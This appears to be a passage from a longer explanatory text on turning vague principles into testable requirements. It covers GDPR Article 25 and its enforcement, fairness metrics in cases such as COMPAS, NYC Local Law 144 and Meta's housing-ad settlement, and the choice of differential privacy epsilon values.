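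Hoepman acknowledged that no design can make an illegitimate use of data legitimate, and that confining data to their stated purpose also takes procedures and organisation. He found many reusable designs for minimising and hiding data, but knew of none for separating data or giving people control. He wanted further research into ways of separating data that also met business needs, because those needs typically led to centralised systems.

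### Article 25, phrase by phrase

Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, made privacy by design compulsory under the name "data protection by design and by default". Breaches carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nearly every phrase in the article specifies part of the requirement but leaves another part undecided.

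| Wording | What it settles | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the controller shall" | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is answerable | Who answers for design decisions by manufacturers and internet standards bodies |
| "the state of the art" | Protection that was once enough may cease to be | Whether a working prototype counts, or only a product on sale |
| "the cost of implementation" | A controller may consider expense | How much expense excuses how much risk |
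| "risks of varying likelihood and severity" | Riskier uses need stronger protection | How to score the risk |
| "at the time of the determination of the means" | The duty starts before any data arrive | What happens if another firm designed the device earlier |
| "appropriate technical and organisational measures" | Staff training and internal rules count as well as software | Which measures are enough |
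| "in an effective manner" | A measure that exists only on paper fails | How to show that a measure works |
| "by default, only personal data which are necessary" | A user who changes no settings gets the leanest processing | What is necessary, since the company states the purpose |

The article gives one example of a measure, pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. Bygrave (2017) recounts in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that the European Parliament's draft left out the reference to cost, while the Commission and the member states' governments included it.

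The default duty in the last row comes closest to a technical requirement, as Cavoukian's second principle did. It is in a separate paragraph that doesn't repeat the qualifications about cost and the state of the art, and Bygrave reads it as a demand for results. Its weak point is the word "necessary". Two-year-old recordings are unnecessary if the voice assistant's purpose is to answer questions, but the company can argue that it needs them if the purpose is "to answer questions and improve speech recognition".

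### Is the wording too vague to work?

Bygrave expected the vagueness to make it hard for regulators to impose stiff penalties for breaking such a general duty, and he expected engineers not to understand it. He wrote that the article's legalese works as "a form of encryption" for people without legal training. He also doubted that the incentives favored compliance, because strong privacy protection conflicts with the way many powerful companies and governments operate, and better drafting would not change that.

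In *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it*, Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good describe a distinction that privacy engineers already use. "Hard" privacy removes the need to trust the company, usually through cryptography, as in the toll system. "Soft" privacy assumes that people will hand over their data and helps them make good decisions about sharing it. A consent screen and a system that never receives the data are very different products, yet a company could present either as an appropriate measure. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, quoted by Dewitte, went further and called Article 25 a "catch-all provision that has no identity of its own".

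Defenders of open wording usually argue that it lets the duty keep pace with technology. The GDPR's preamble says protection should be technologically neutral, and the history of anonymisation supports this. A law from the 1990s might well have required companies to strip names from their records, but research collected by Troncoso shows that this would not have kept people anonymous. Postcode, gender and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population. In the phone records of 1.5 million people, four points in place and time identified 95% of them.

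But the same history suggests that lawmakers can specify the result without specifying the technique. In 2014 the EU's privacy regulators set out three questions for deciding whether a dataset is anonymous: can anyone still single out a person, link two records, or infer something about an individual? The questions aren't tied to any technology, so they also apply to methods invented since. They are also much easier to test than a standard such as "appropriate".

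Courts can supply the missing detail too. In *I v Finland* (2008), which Bygrave describes, a woman with HIV suspected that people without authorisation had read her hospital records. The hospital kept no full log of who had opened them, so she couldn't prove it. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life, because a right to compensation afterwards was not enough without practical protection against unauthorised access. The court also said the hospital could have let only the staff treating her open her file, or kept a log of everyone who opened it.

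Bygrave himself ends up near the defenders. He thinks it unreasonable to expect Article 25 to contain detailed guidance, which others have to develop.

### What the guidelines and standards added

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, supplied some of that detail in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2019), finalised in 2020. The board's central requirement is effectiveness, and a controller has to be able to show that its measures work, for example with performance indicators. "State of the art" refers to technology available on the market, which would exclude a laboratory prototype. A controller need not choose an expensive measure if a cheaper one is equally effective, but inability to pay does not excuse a breach.

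The guidelines are most useful in their examples. In one, a bookshop has an online order form that asks for date of birth, phone number and home address. The shop doesn't need all of these to sell a book, and it doesn't need a home address to deliver an e-book, so it makes a separate form for e-books without that field. A web developer can act on this example directly. The board is less specific on harder questions. Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023), in *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, a review for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, note that the guidelines do not specify which privacy technologies would satisfy the law.

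Standards bodies have been slow and cautious. The European Commission asked for a European standard on privacy by design in January 2015, and EN 17529 appeared in 2022. Unlike Article 25, it addresses manufacturers. The international standard ISO 31700 followed in 2023, with 30 requirements for consumer products and services. These are high-level and don't prescribe particular methods or technologies. Michelakaki and Barros Vale point out that a company can meet all 30 and still breach the GDPR, although conformity may help it argue its case.

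### What regulators have punished

Michelakaki and Barros Vale found more than 150 regulators' decisions that mentioned Article 25. They analysed 82 regulators' decisions and ten court rulings, all from before March 2023. The subjects ranged from parcel deliveries to an AI system that judged callers' emotions. They chose the cases they considered most important, so the sample shows that regulators use Article 25, but not how often they enforce it.

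Four decisions, three of them by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, give an idea of the design choices at issue.

| Decision | Design choice | Fine imposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deutsche Wohnen, Berlin, 2019 | A landlord's archive had no way to delete old tenants' data | €14.5 million |
| Meta, Ireland, 2022 | Facebook and Instagram tools for finding contacts let outsiders match phone numbers to profiles on a huge scale | €265 million |
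| TikTok, Ireland, 2023 | Children's accounts were public by default | €345 million, partly for other breaches |
| Meta, Ireland, 2024 | A flaw in a Facebook video tool gave people full access to other users' accounts | €251 million, of which €240 million under Article 25 |

An engineer can test each of these by checking whether the archive can erase one tenant's file, whether a new 14-year-old's account is private, and whether a stranger with a million random phone numbers can find out whose they are. Before the decisions, a company could have argued that Article 25 did not specifically require any of this.

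The 2022 Meta fine rested entirely on Article 25, so the prediction that stiff penalties would be difficult looks too pessimistic, and the description "no identity of its own" looks overstated. In the landlord's case, however, a Berlin court halted the proceedings in 2021, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that regulators can fine a company directly, but only for an intentional or negligent breach.

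The complaint about guidance has held up better. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found most regulators reluctant to say which measure would have been appropriate, so companies learn that a design was wrong but have to guess how much better the next one must be. Regulators also disagree about when to apply Article 25. Some apply it before any data processing has begun, while others hesitate to find a breach if the incident was isolated or no other data protection principle was violated.

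The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would narrow what Article 25 covers without rewriting the article. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person concerned, even if another company could. A firm holding coded records might then owe no duty of privacy by design for them, and the argument would shift from which measures are "appropriate" to which means of identification are "realistic".

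### What engineers took privacy to mean

In *Privacy by Designers*, Hadar and colleagues (2018) interviewed 27 software developers about how they handled privacy. The developers mostly described privacy in terms of data security, so they thought mainly of threats from outside the organisation. On that view, the voice assistant is private if hackers cannot reach the recordings. Developers who think this way pay little attention to what the company itself does with the recordings, which was the main concern in the toll design. The developers also tended to prefer policy solutions, such as rules about access, to those built into a system's architecture. Their organisation's privacy climate strongly influenced what they did.

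For *Engineering Privacy by Design: Are Engineers Ready to Live Up to the Challenge?* (2019), Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich interviewed six senior engineers at leading technology companies and research institutions. They found a lack of perceived responsibility for privacy, a sense of having little control or autonomy, and frustration in dealing with lawyers.

Neither study can show how common these attitudes are, especially the one with only six participants. Together, though, they suggest why a vague duty causes more trouble in software than it might in a courtroom. A judge knows that interpreting a word like "appropriate" is part of the job, but an engineer may replace it with a familiar idea, such as encryption, without noticing that it needs interpreting. An engineer may also assume that the legal department has already interpreted it.

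### A procedure for settling the meaning

A team can make such a substitution explicit before it writes a requirement. For the promise that the voice assistant will respect users' privacy, this takes four steps.

1. **List the rival readings.** "Respect privacy" could mean confidentiality (no outsider can get at the recordings), minimisation (the company keeps only what it needs to answer the user) or control (the company keeps only what the user has agreed to).

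2. **Find a case on which they differ.** All three readings condemn a public leak, so a leak is useless for telling them apart. Two less dramatic cases separate them completely:

| Reading | Encrypted recordings kept for two years without asking | The same, but only for users who opted in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Minimisation | Breach | Breach |
| Control | Breach | Acceptable |

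3. **Choose.** Someone with authority over the product has to decide, because the three readings lead to different systems. If the company chooses minimisation, the 24-hour deletion rule makes sense, but it must also cover transcripts. If it chooses control, it needs an opt-in screen and a record of each user's answer.

4. **Record why.** The note should name the rejected readings, the cases that separated them and what the choice costs. Under minimisation, the company gives up ordinary users' recordings as a way of checking for misheard accents, so the note should say how it will check instead.

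A company can still pick the cheapest reading, but a regulator who reads the note can then dispute a specific choice. The team can also test its wording by giving two assessors a few new cases, such as a recording that a user has reported as faulty, and comparing their verdicts. Any case they disagree on goes back to step 2.

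## Choosing what to measure: fairness

Once a team has settled what a principle means, it needs something to measure. Researchers have turned fairness into many different formulas, and software usually cannot satisfy them all, so somebody has to choose. New York City has adopted a numerical measure of fairness for hiring software, and the US Justice Department adopted one for Facebook's housing advertisements. Few employers published the New York figure, while Facebook's owner, Meta, met its targets.

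### Three definitions of fair

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. An analyst who later learns which defendants reoffended can count four outcomes in each group of defendants: true positives (TP, flagged and did reoffend), false positives (FP, flagged but did not), false negatives (FN, not flagged but did) and true negatives (TN, not flagged and did not). Three common definitions of fairness compare different fractions of these counts across groups.

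| Definition | In words | Must be equal across groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal selection rates | The software flags the same share of each group | (TP + FP) / everyone |
| Equal error rates | It wrongly flags the same share of those who do not reoffend, and misses the same share of those who do | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equal precision | The same share of flagged people in each group go on to reoffend | TP / (TP + FP) |

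Each definition addresses a reasonable complaint. Defendants who would have stayed out of trouble care about false positives, because a wrong flag might keep them in jail. A judge needs equal precision so that a flag means the same thing for each group. Equal selection rates appeal to people who think the software should not burden one group more than another, whatever the records show.

### Why software cannot satisfy all three

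Suppose software predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate, or the share who will reoffend, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the software has 80% precision (80% of the people it flags will reoffend) and 80% recall (it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend).

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% recall) | 400 | 160 |
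| Flagged in total (80% precision) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a wrong flag as someone like that in group B. The reason is visible in a formula that ties the quantities together, where *b* is the base rate:

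false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × *b* / (1 − *b*)

For group A this gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05. Recall and precision are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the last factor, which the software's designer does not control.

The designer could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 160 people in group B instead of 40, but this would lower precision in that group to 50%. Equalising selection rates would require even more wrong flags. The software would have to flag 500 people in group B, including at least 300 who will not reoffend, because only 200 will.

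Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the general result. If base rates differ, precision and both error rates cannot all be equal across groups, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for software that gives each person a probability instead of a flag. They required the probabilities to be accurate within each group and the average probability to be the same across groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. These conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those two cases nearly holds.

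### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers addressed a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores had similar precision for both groups. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of the black defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend, as did 59% of the white ones.

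ProPublica compared error rates and Northpointe compared precision, and both calculated correctly. In the county they studied, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect tool could not have had the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups.

A legislature can still write a fairness requirement, even though the proofs rule out demanding every kind of equality at once. It can demand one kind and limit how unequal groups may be on the others. To choose, it has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends on what a flag does to people. There is a strong case for controlling false positives if a flag leads to jail, but if it leads to a place on a drug treatment programme, the people the software misses lose out. Chouldechova (2016) made a similar point in the first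 version of her paper, calling fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and warning that an unbiased instrument can still do disproportionate harm, depending on how and where people use it.

Whichever fairness measure a company chooses, someone will be able to criticize the result using another. A company that picks equal precision should expect a journalist to calculate its error rates, as ProPublica did, and should write down the reasons for its choice beforehand.

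### Does the number measure fairness at all?

This arithmetic assumes the data are accurate. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but the records contain only the crimes the police learned of. Suppose 500 people in each of the two groups above commit a new offence, and the police arrest all 500 in group A but only 200 in group B. The records would then show base rates of 50% and 20%, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. Some of group B's "false positives" would be people who reoffended but were never caught, and none of the three definitions would correct for that.

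In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply tools from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. They call the thing itself a construct and the procedure for measuring it an operationalisation, and they argue that many of the harms blamed on unfair software come from a mismatch between the two. They also treat fairness as a construct, and argue that people who seem to be arguing about formulas are often disagreeing about what fairness is, which more data won't settle.

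Jacobs and Wallach's framework tests a measure for reliability and validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) summarises reliability as the stability of scores over time, and validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. The framework divides validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) condenses into plain questions. Several would help anyone drafting a requirement. Content validity concerns whether the measure covers everything relevant in the construct. For example, comparing how many men and women a hiring tool rejects leaves out whether disabled applicants could use the tool at all. Discriminant validity concerns what else the measure picks up. Arrest records, for instance, also reflect policing. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people start using the measure, which mattered a great deal for Meta's advertisements.

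No measure passes all of these tests, so a regulator who waits for one that does will never regulate. But Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so the tests can show which of two flawed measures is better and what a second measure should cover.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

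Suppose a tool passes 100 of 400 men and 54 of 300 women.

- Men's selection rate: 100 / 400 = 25%.
- Women's selection rate: 54 / 300 = 18%.
- Women's impact ratio: 18% / 25% = 0.72.

American employment lawyers usually judge this ratio by the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The ratio for the tool in the example is below 0.8, and would reach exactly 0.8 if the tool passed six more women.

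The rule is only a rough guide. If a tool passes two of five men and one of five women, the ratio is 0.5, but passing one more woman would raise it to 1. A low ratio also doesn't settle a discrimination case, because the employer can still defend the tool by showing that it tests something the job requires.

New York City adopted the ratio but not the 0.8 threshold, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with Local Law 144. A rejected applicant might still use that figure in a lawsuit under another law. For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, so an employer who interviews only the top 5% could publish a reassuring ratio while the gap at the top is much wider.

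Auditors can also hide a gap by accident when they add jobs together. Here a tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Men passed | Women passed | Women's impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.8 |
| Both together | 90 of 300 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 1.0 |

Women do worse in each job, yet the combined ratio is perfect because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not address this difference, and that its worked example appears to merge data across positions and even employers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

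### Employers who decide for themselves whether the law applies

These flaws matter less because few employers have published a ratio. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and the required candidate notices from 13.

Outsiders could not tell whether the hundreds of companies without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can decide that the tool falls outside the law, and doesn't have to disclose that decision. A website with no audit could therefore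 belong to an employer that uses no such tool, one that has judged its tool exempt, or one that is ignoring the law. The researchers called this result "null compliance".

Employers' discretion also affects which audits the public sees. Wright and colleagues suggest it may explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since publishing the result would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. So the published ratios can't be treated as a representative sample of how hiring tools perform.

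The city's enforcement did not make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, says the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

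The gap between 17 and one suggests that a more diligent agency would have caught more, even under the law's current wording. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has committed to most of the recommendations. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. But better inspectors would still have to establish how much weight each silent employer's recruiters give to a score, which is hard to do from outside the company.

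### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. One allegation was that Facebook's delivery algorithms skewed who saw housing ads. Even if a landlord aimed an ad at everyone in a city, the software might show it mostly to one race or sex because it predicted who would find the ad relevant. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within a week. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, a trivial sum for Meta but the maximum under the act, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The more demanding term was a promise to build a "variance reduction system" and meet numerical targets under a court's supervision.

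The targets compare two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms, weighted by how many ads each person saw. The actual audience consists of the people who were shown this ad, weighted by impressions, meaning the number of times it appeared on their screens. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares of the two audiences. (It isn't the variance of statistics textbooks.)

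Suppose the audience eligible to see an ad for a flat is 55% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, but those groups receive 65%, 20%, 5% and 10% of the impressions, respectively.

variance = ½ × (10 + 0 + 10 + 0) = 10%

For the two audiences to match, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from White to African American users. Each time a housing ad could appear on someone's screen, it competes in an automatic auction, and Meta's system raises or lowers the ad's bid to correct the imbalance so far.

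The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets in January 2023, with three deadlines. Each target is the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions are listed below, with the results that Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed for May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | From 31 December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
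| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and paid the independent reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. Meta did not give it data on individual users, so Guidehouse tested the sampling and the estimates of race on ten million invented users. This meant it could find errors in the calculation but had little means of finding errors in the totals.

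Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical ads and declared only one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on for that copy. The ads were for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex, on a budget of $20 an ad. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Sex was less of a problem, since the variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 ads even without the system.

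The requirement worked by its own measure, but it is less certain whether it helped people find homes. In the same experiments, turning the system on cut the number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% on average and raised the advertiser's cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The settlement allowed this because its targets limited the gap between groups but set no minimum for how many people an ad must reach.

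Imana and colleagues also found loopholes in the wording. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if the eligible audience is evenly split, because the targets are based on impressions, not people. The targets also gave every ad above the minimum size the same weight. Using the sizes of 2024 political ads, the researchers estimated that if Meta had applied its permitted exceptions to the largest 19% of ads, about 79% of all impressions could have been exempt from the 10% limit for race. They did not show that Meta had done this.

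Their most telling comparison involves job and credit ads, for which Meta had volunteered to use the same system but no court had set targets. The researchers ran the hair-product ad again under each label, on three audiences. Black users received 43–44% of the impressions when the ad carried the housing label, 55–60% when it carried the employment or credit label, and 60–65% with the system off. The researchers estimated that only the housing version came within the 10% limit. This is limited evidence, because they tested one ad on three audiences and had to infer Meta's baseline. Still, Meta used the same system under all three labels, and the correction was much weaker where nobody could enforce it.

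When the settlement was signed, the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had "never been a question of feasibility" but of will. The housing results support his claim about feasibility, at least for this narrow measure.

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, ending the court's oversight and Meta's duty to meet the targets. In July 2026, Meta's advertising terms still required housing advertisers to declare their ads and use restricted targeting, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. But those rules govern whom advertisers may target, and the lawsuit was also about how Meta's software then delivered the ads. Without the four-monthly reports, outsiders would have to buy their own test ads to check whether housing ads still stay within the limits.

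### Federal and state law in late 2026

Both numbers come from a broader doctrine in American law called disparate impact. Under this doctrine, an employer or landlord can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if the exclusion is unintentional, unless the practice has an adequate justification. The federal government is now trying to abandon the doctrine, although it suits software well because an algorithm has no intentions for a court to examine.

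Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reports, and the other agencies that use the guidelines could keep applying them.

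The four-fifths rule may therefore lose its main federal backer, but workers can still sue for disparate impact. Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that it survives there and in state and local law. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question for any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That is very close to asking whether the device is valid, which an impact ratio can't show.

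States have moved in different directions. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to start.

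The new Colorado law drops both duties. It keeps requirements on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping for software that helps make important decisions about people, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The old act's duty of "reasonable care" did not specify a metric, but under the new law a company can meet every duty without checking whether its software treats groups differently.

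### Questions to ask of a fairness requirement

Readers can use four questions to test any fairness requirement, whether it is a company's internal checklist, a city law or a European standard on bias.

A fairness metric should specify the unit it counts and what must not get worse. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of impressions, and they want regulators to explicitly address levelling down, where groups become more equal because some are made worse off. They also tested a different way of spreading an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Fairness therefore did not require the fall in reach under Meta's system.

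Measuring fairness also requires choosing which groups to compare. The complaint against Meta also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, national origin and family status, but the targets covered only sex and race. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations such as Hispanic women, but leaves out age and disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic inclusiveness among the law's problems. They run a firm that sells audit software, so they have an interest in broader audits, but the omission is clear from the law itself.

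Comparing outcomes between groups requires data on who belongs to each group. Meta does not record its users' race, so the system estimated it from surnames and postal areas, and assigned a user to a group if the estimated probability was at least 50%. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to that cut-off. Larger employers in the United States have had better data because they must report the make-up of their workforce to the government. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing those reports. If it does, outsiders will find it harder to see patterns that might justify examining an employer's software.

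In New York, employers decide privately whether the requirement applies to them. Meta's advertisers also had to declare their own housing ads, but Meta ran a separate check for undeclared ones. Every four months, it had to tell the Justice Department how many housing ads in a sample its process had missed. New York could similarly require employers to register any software that scores or ranks applicants, and to give a reason whenever they consider it exempt. An employer that used such software without registering it would be in breach, and an inspector could prove this without knowing how much weight a recruiter gave to the score.

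## Setting a threshold and keeping it current

New York City adopted the impact ratio without setting a minimum. Even with an excellent measure, someone still has to choose the threshold. Privacy researchers have had such a measure since 2006, yet organisations that use it have chosen values from about 2 to nearly 20. Lawmakers who regulate the most capable AI models did set thresholds, but these are going out of date.

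### A limit on what one person's data can reveal

Published statistics can expose people even without names. If a firm reports that its ten employees earn €40,000 on average, and the remaining nine average €39,000 after one resigns, anyone can work out that the person who left earned €49,000.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results, and it measures how much protection the noise gives. The definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

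Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0, the result wouldn't depend on the data at all, so privacy would be perfect but the statistics would be useless. A larger ε allows more accurate results, but they can reveal more about each person's data.

The simplest example, randomised response, is older than the definition. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 as a way of asking embarrassing questions in surveys. In a common version, each person privately flips a coin before answering whether they have taken drugs. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails.

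- Someone who has taken drugs says yes with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.
- Someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A yes is three times as likely from the first person as from the second, and a no is three times as likely from the second. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose the interviewer had put the chance that a particular person took drugs at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A yes triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, and learning how everyone else answered can't raise that further. The interviewer can still estimate how many people took drugs. If nobody had, about 25% would say yes. If 35% say yes, the true share is about 2 × (35% − 25%) = 20%.

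### From 2 to nearly 20

The same arithmetic works for any ε, so it gives a rough way to compare the values that organisations have chosen.

| Release | ε | What the ε covers | Highest level a 10% suspicion could reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-coin survey | 1.1 | One answer | 25% |
| VaultGemma, a Google language model (2025) | 2 | One training passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) | 45% |
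| Apple's statistics on emoji use | 4 | One contribution a day | 86% |
| 2020 US Census, redistricting data | 19.61 | One person's data across all the tables | Over 99.99% |

(VaultGemma and the census use a slightly looser definition, which adds an allowance of about one in ten billion to the right-hand side of the formula.)

The last column shows the worst case, in which an attacker knows everything except one person's data and gets the most revealing result possible. The Census Bureau spread its ε of 19.61 over many tables, so someone after a single fact would normally learn much less. But with ε that large, e^ε is above 300 million, and the formula alone guarantees almost nothing. The bureau has to rely on other evidence, such as simulated attacks, to argue that the tables are safe.

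The figures in the rows also measure different things. Apple's figure is for one day, and the ε values of repeated releases add up, so 30 daily contributions could reach a total of 120. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) found that the software renewed its allowance every day and permitted a total ε of up to 16 a day across four features. Apple responds that it discards the identifiers that would link one day's contributions to the next, but this helps only if users trust Apple to do it.

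VaultGemma has the lowest ε of the three real releases, but its guarantee applies to each passage rather than each person. A secret that appears in one passage gets strong protection, while someone whose address appears on 500 web pages gets far less. The guarantee also reduced the model's quality, which Google judged roughly comparable to that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

The Census Bureau ended up with such a high ε because it came to give more weight to accuracy, since states use the tables to draw electoral districts. Its early trial tables used an ε of 4.5. In April 2021 it published a version at 12.2, and in June, after users of the data had complained about errors, it settled on 19.61.

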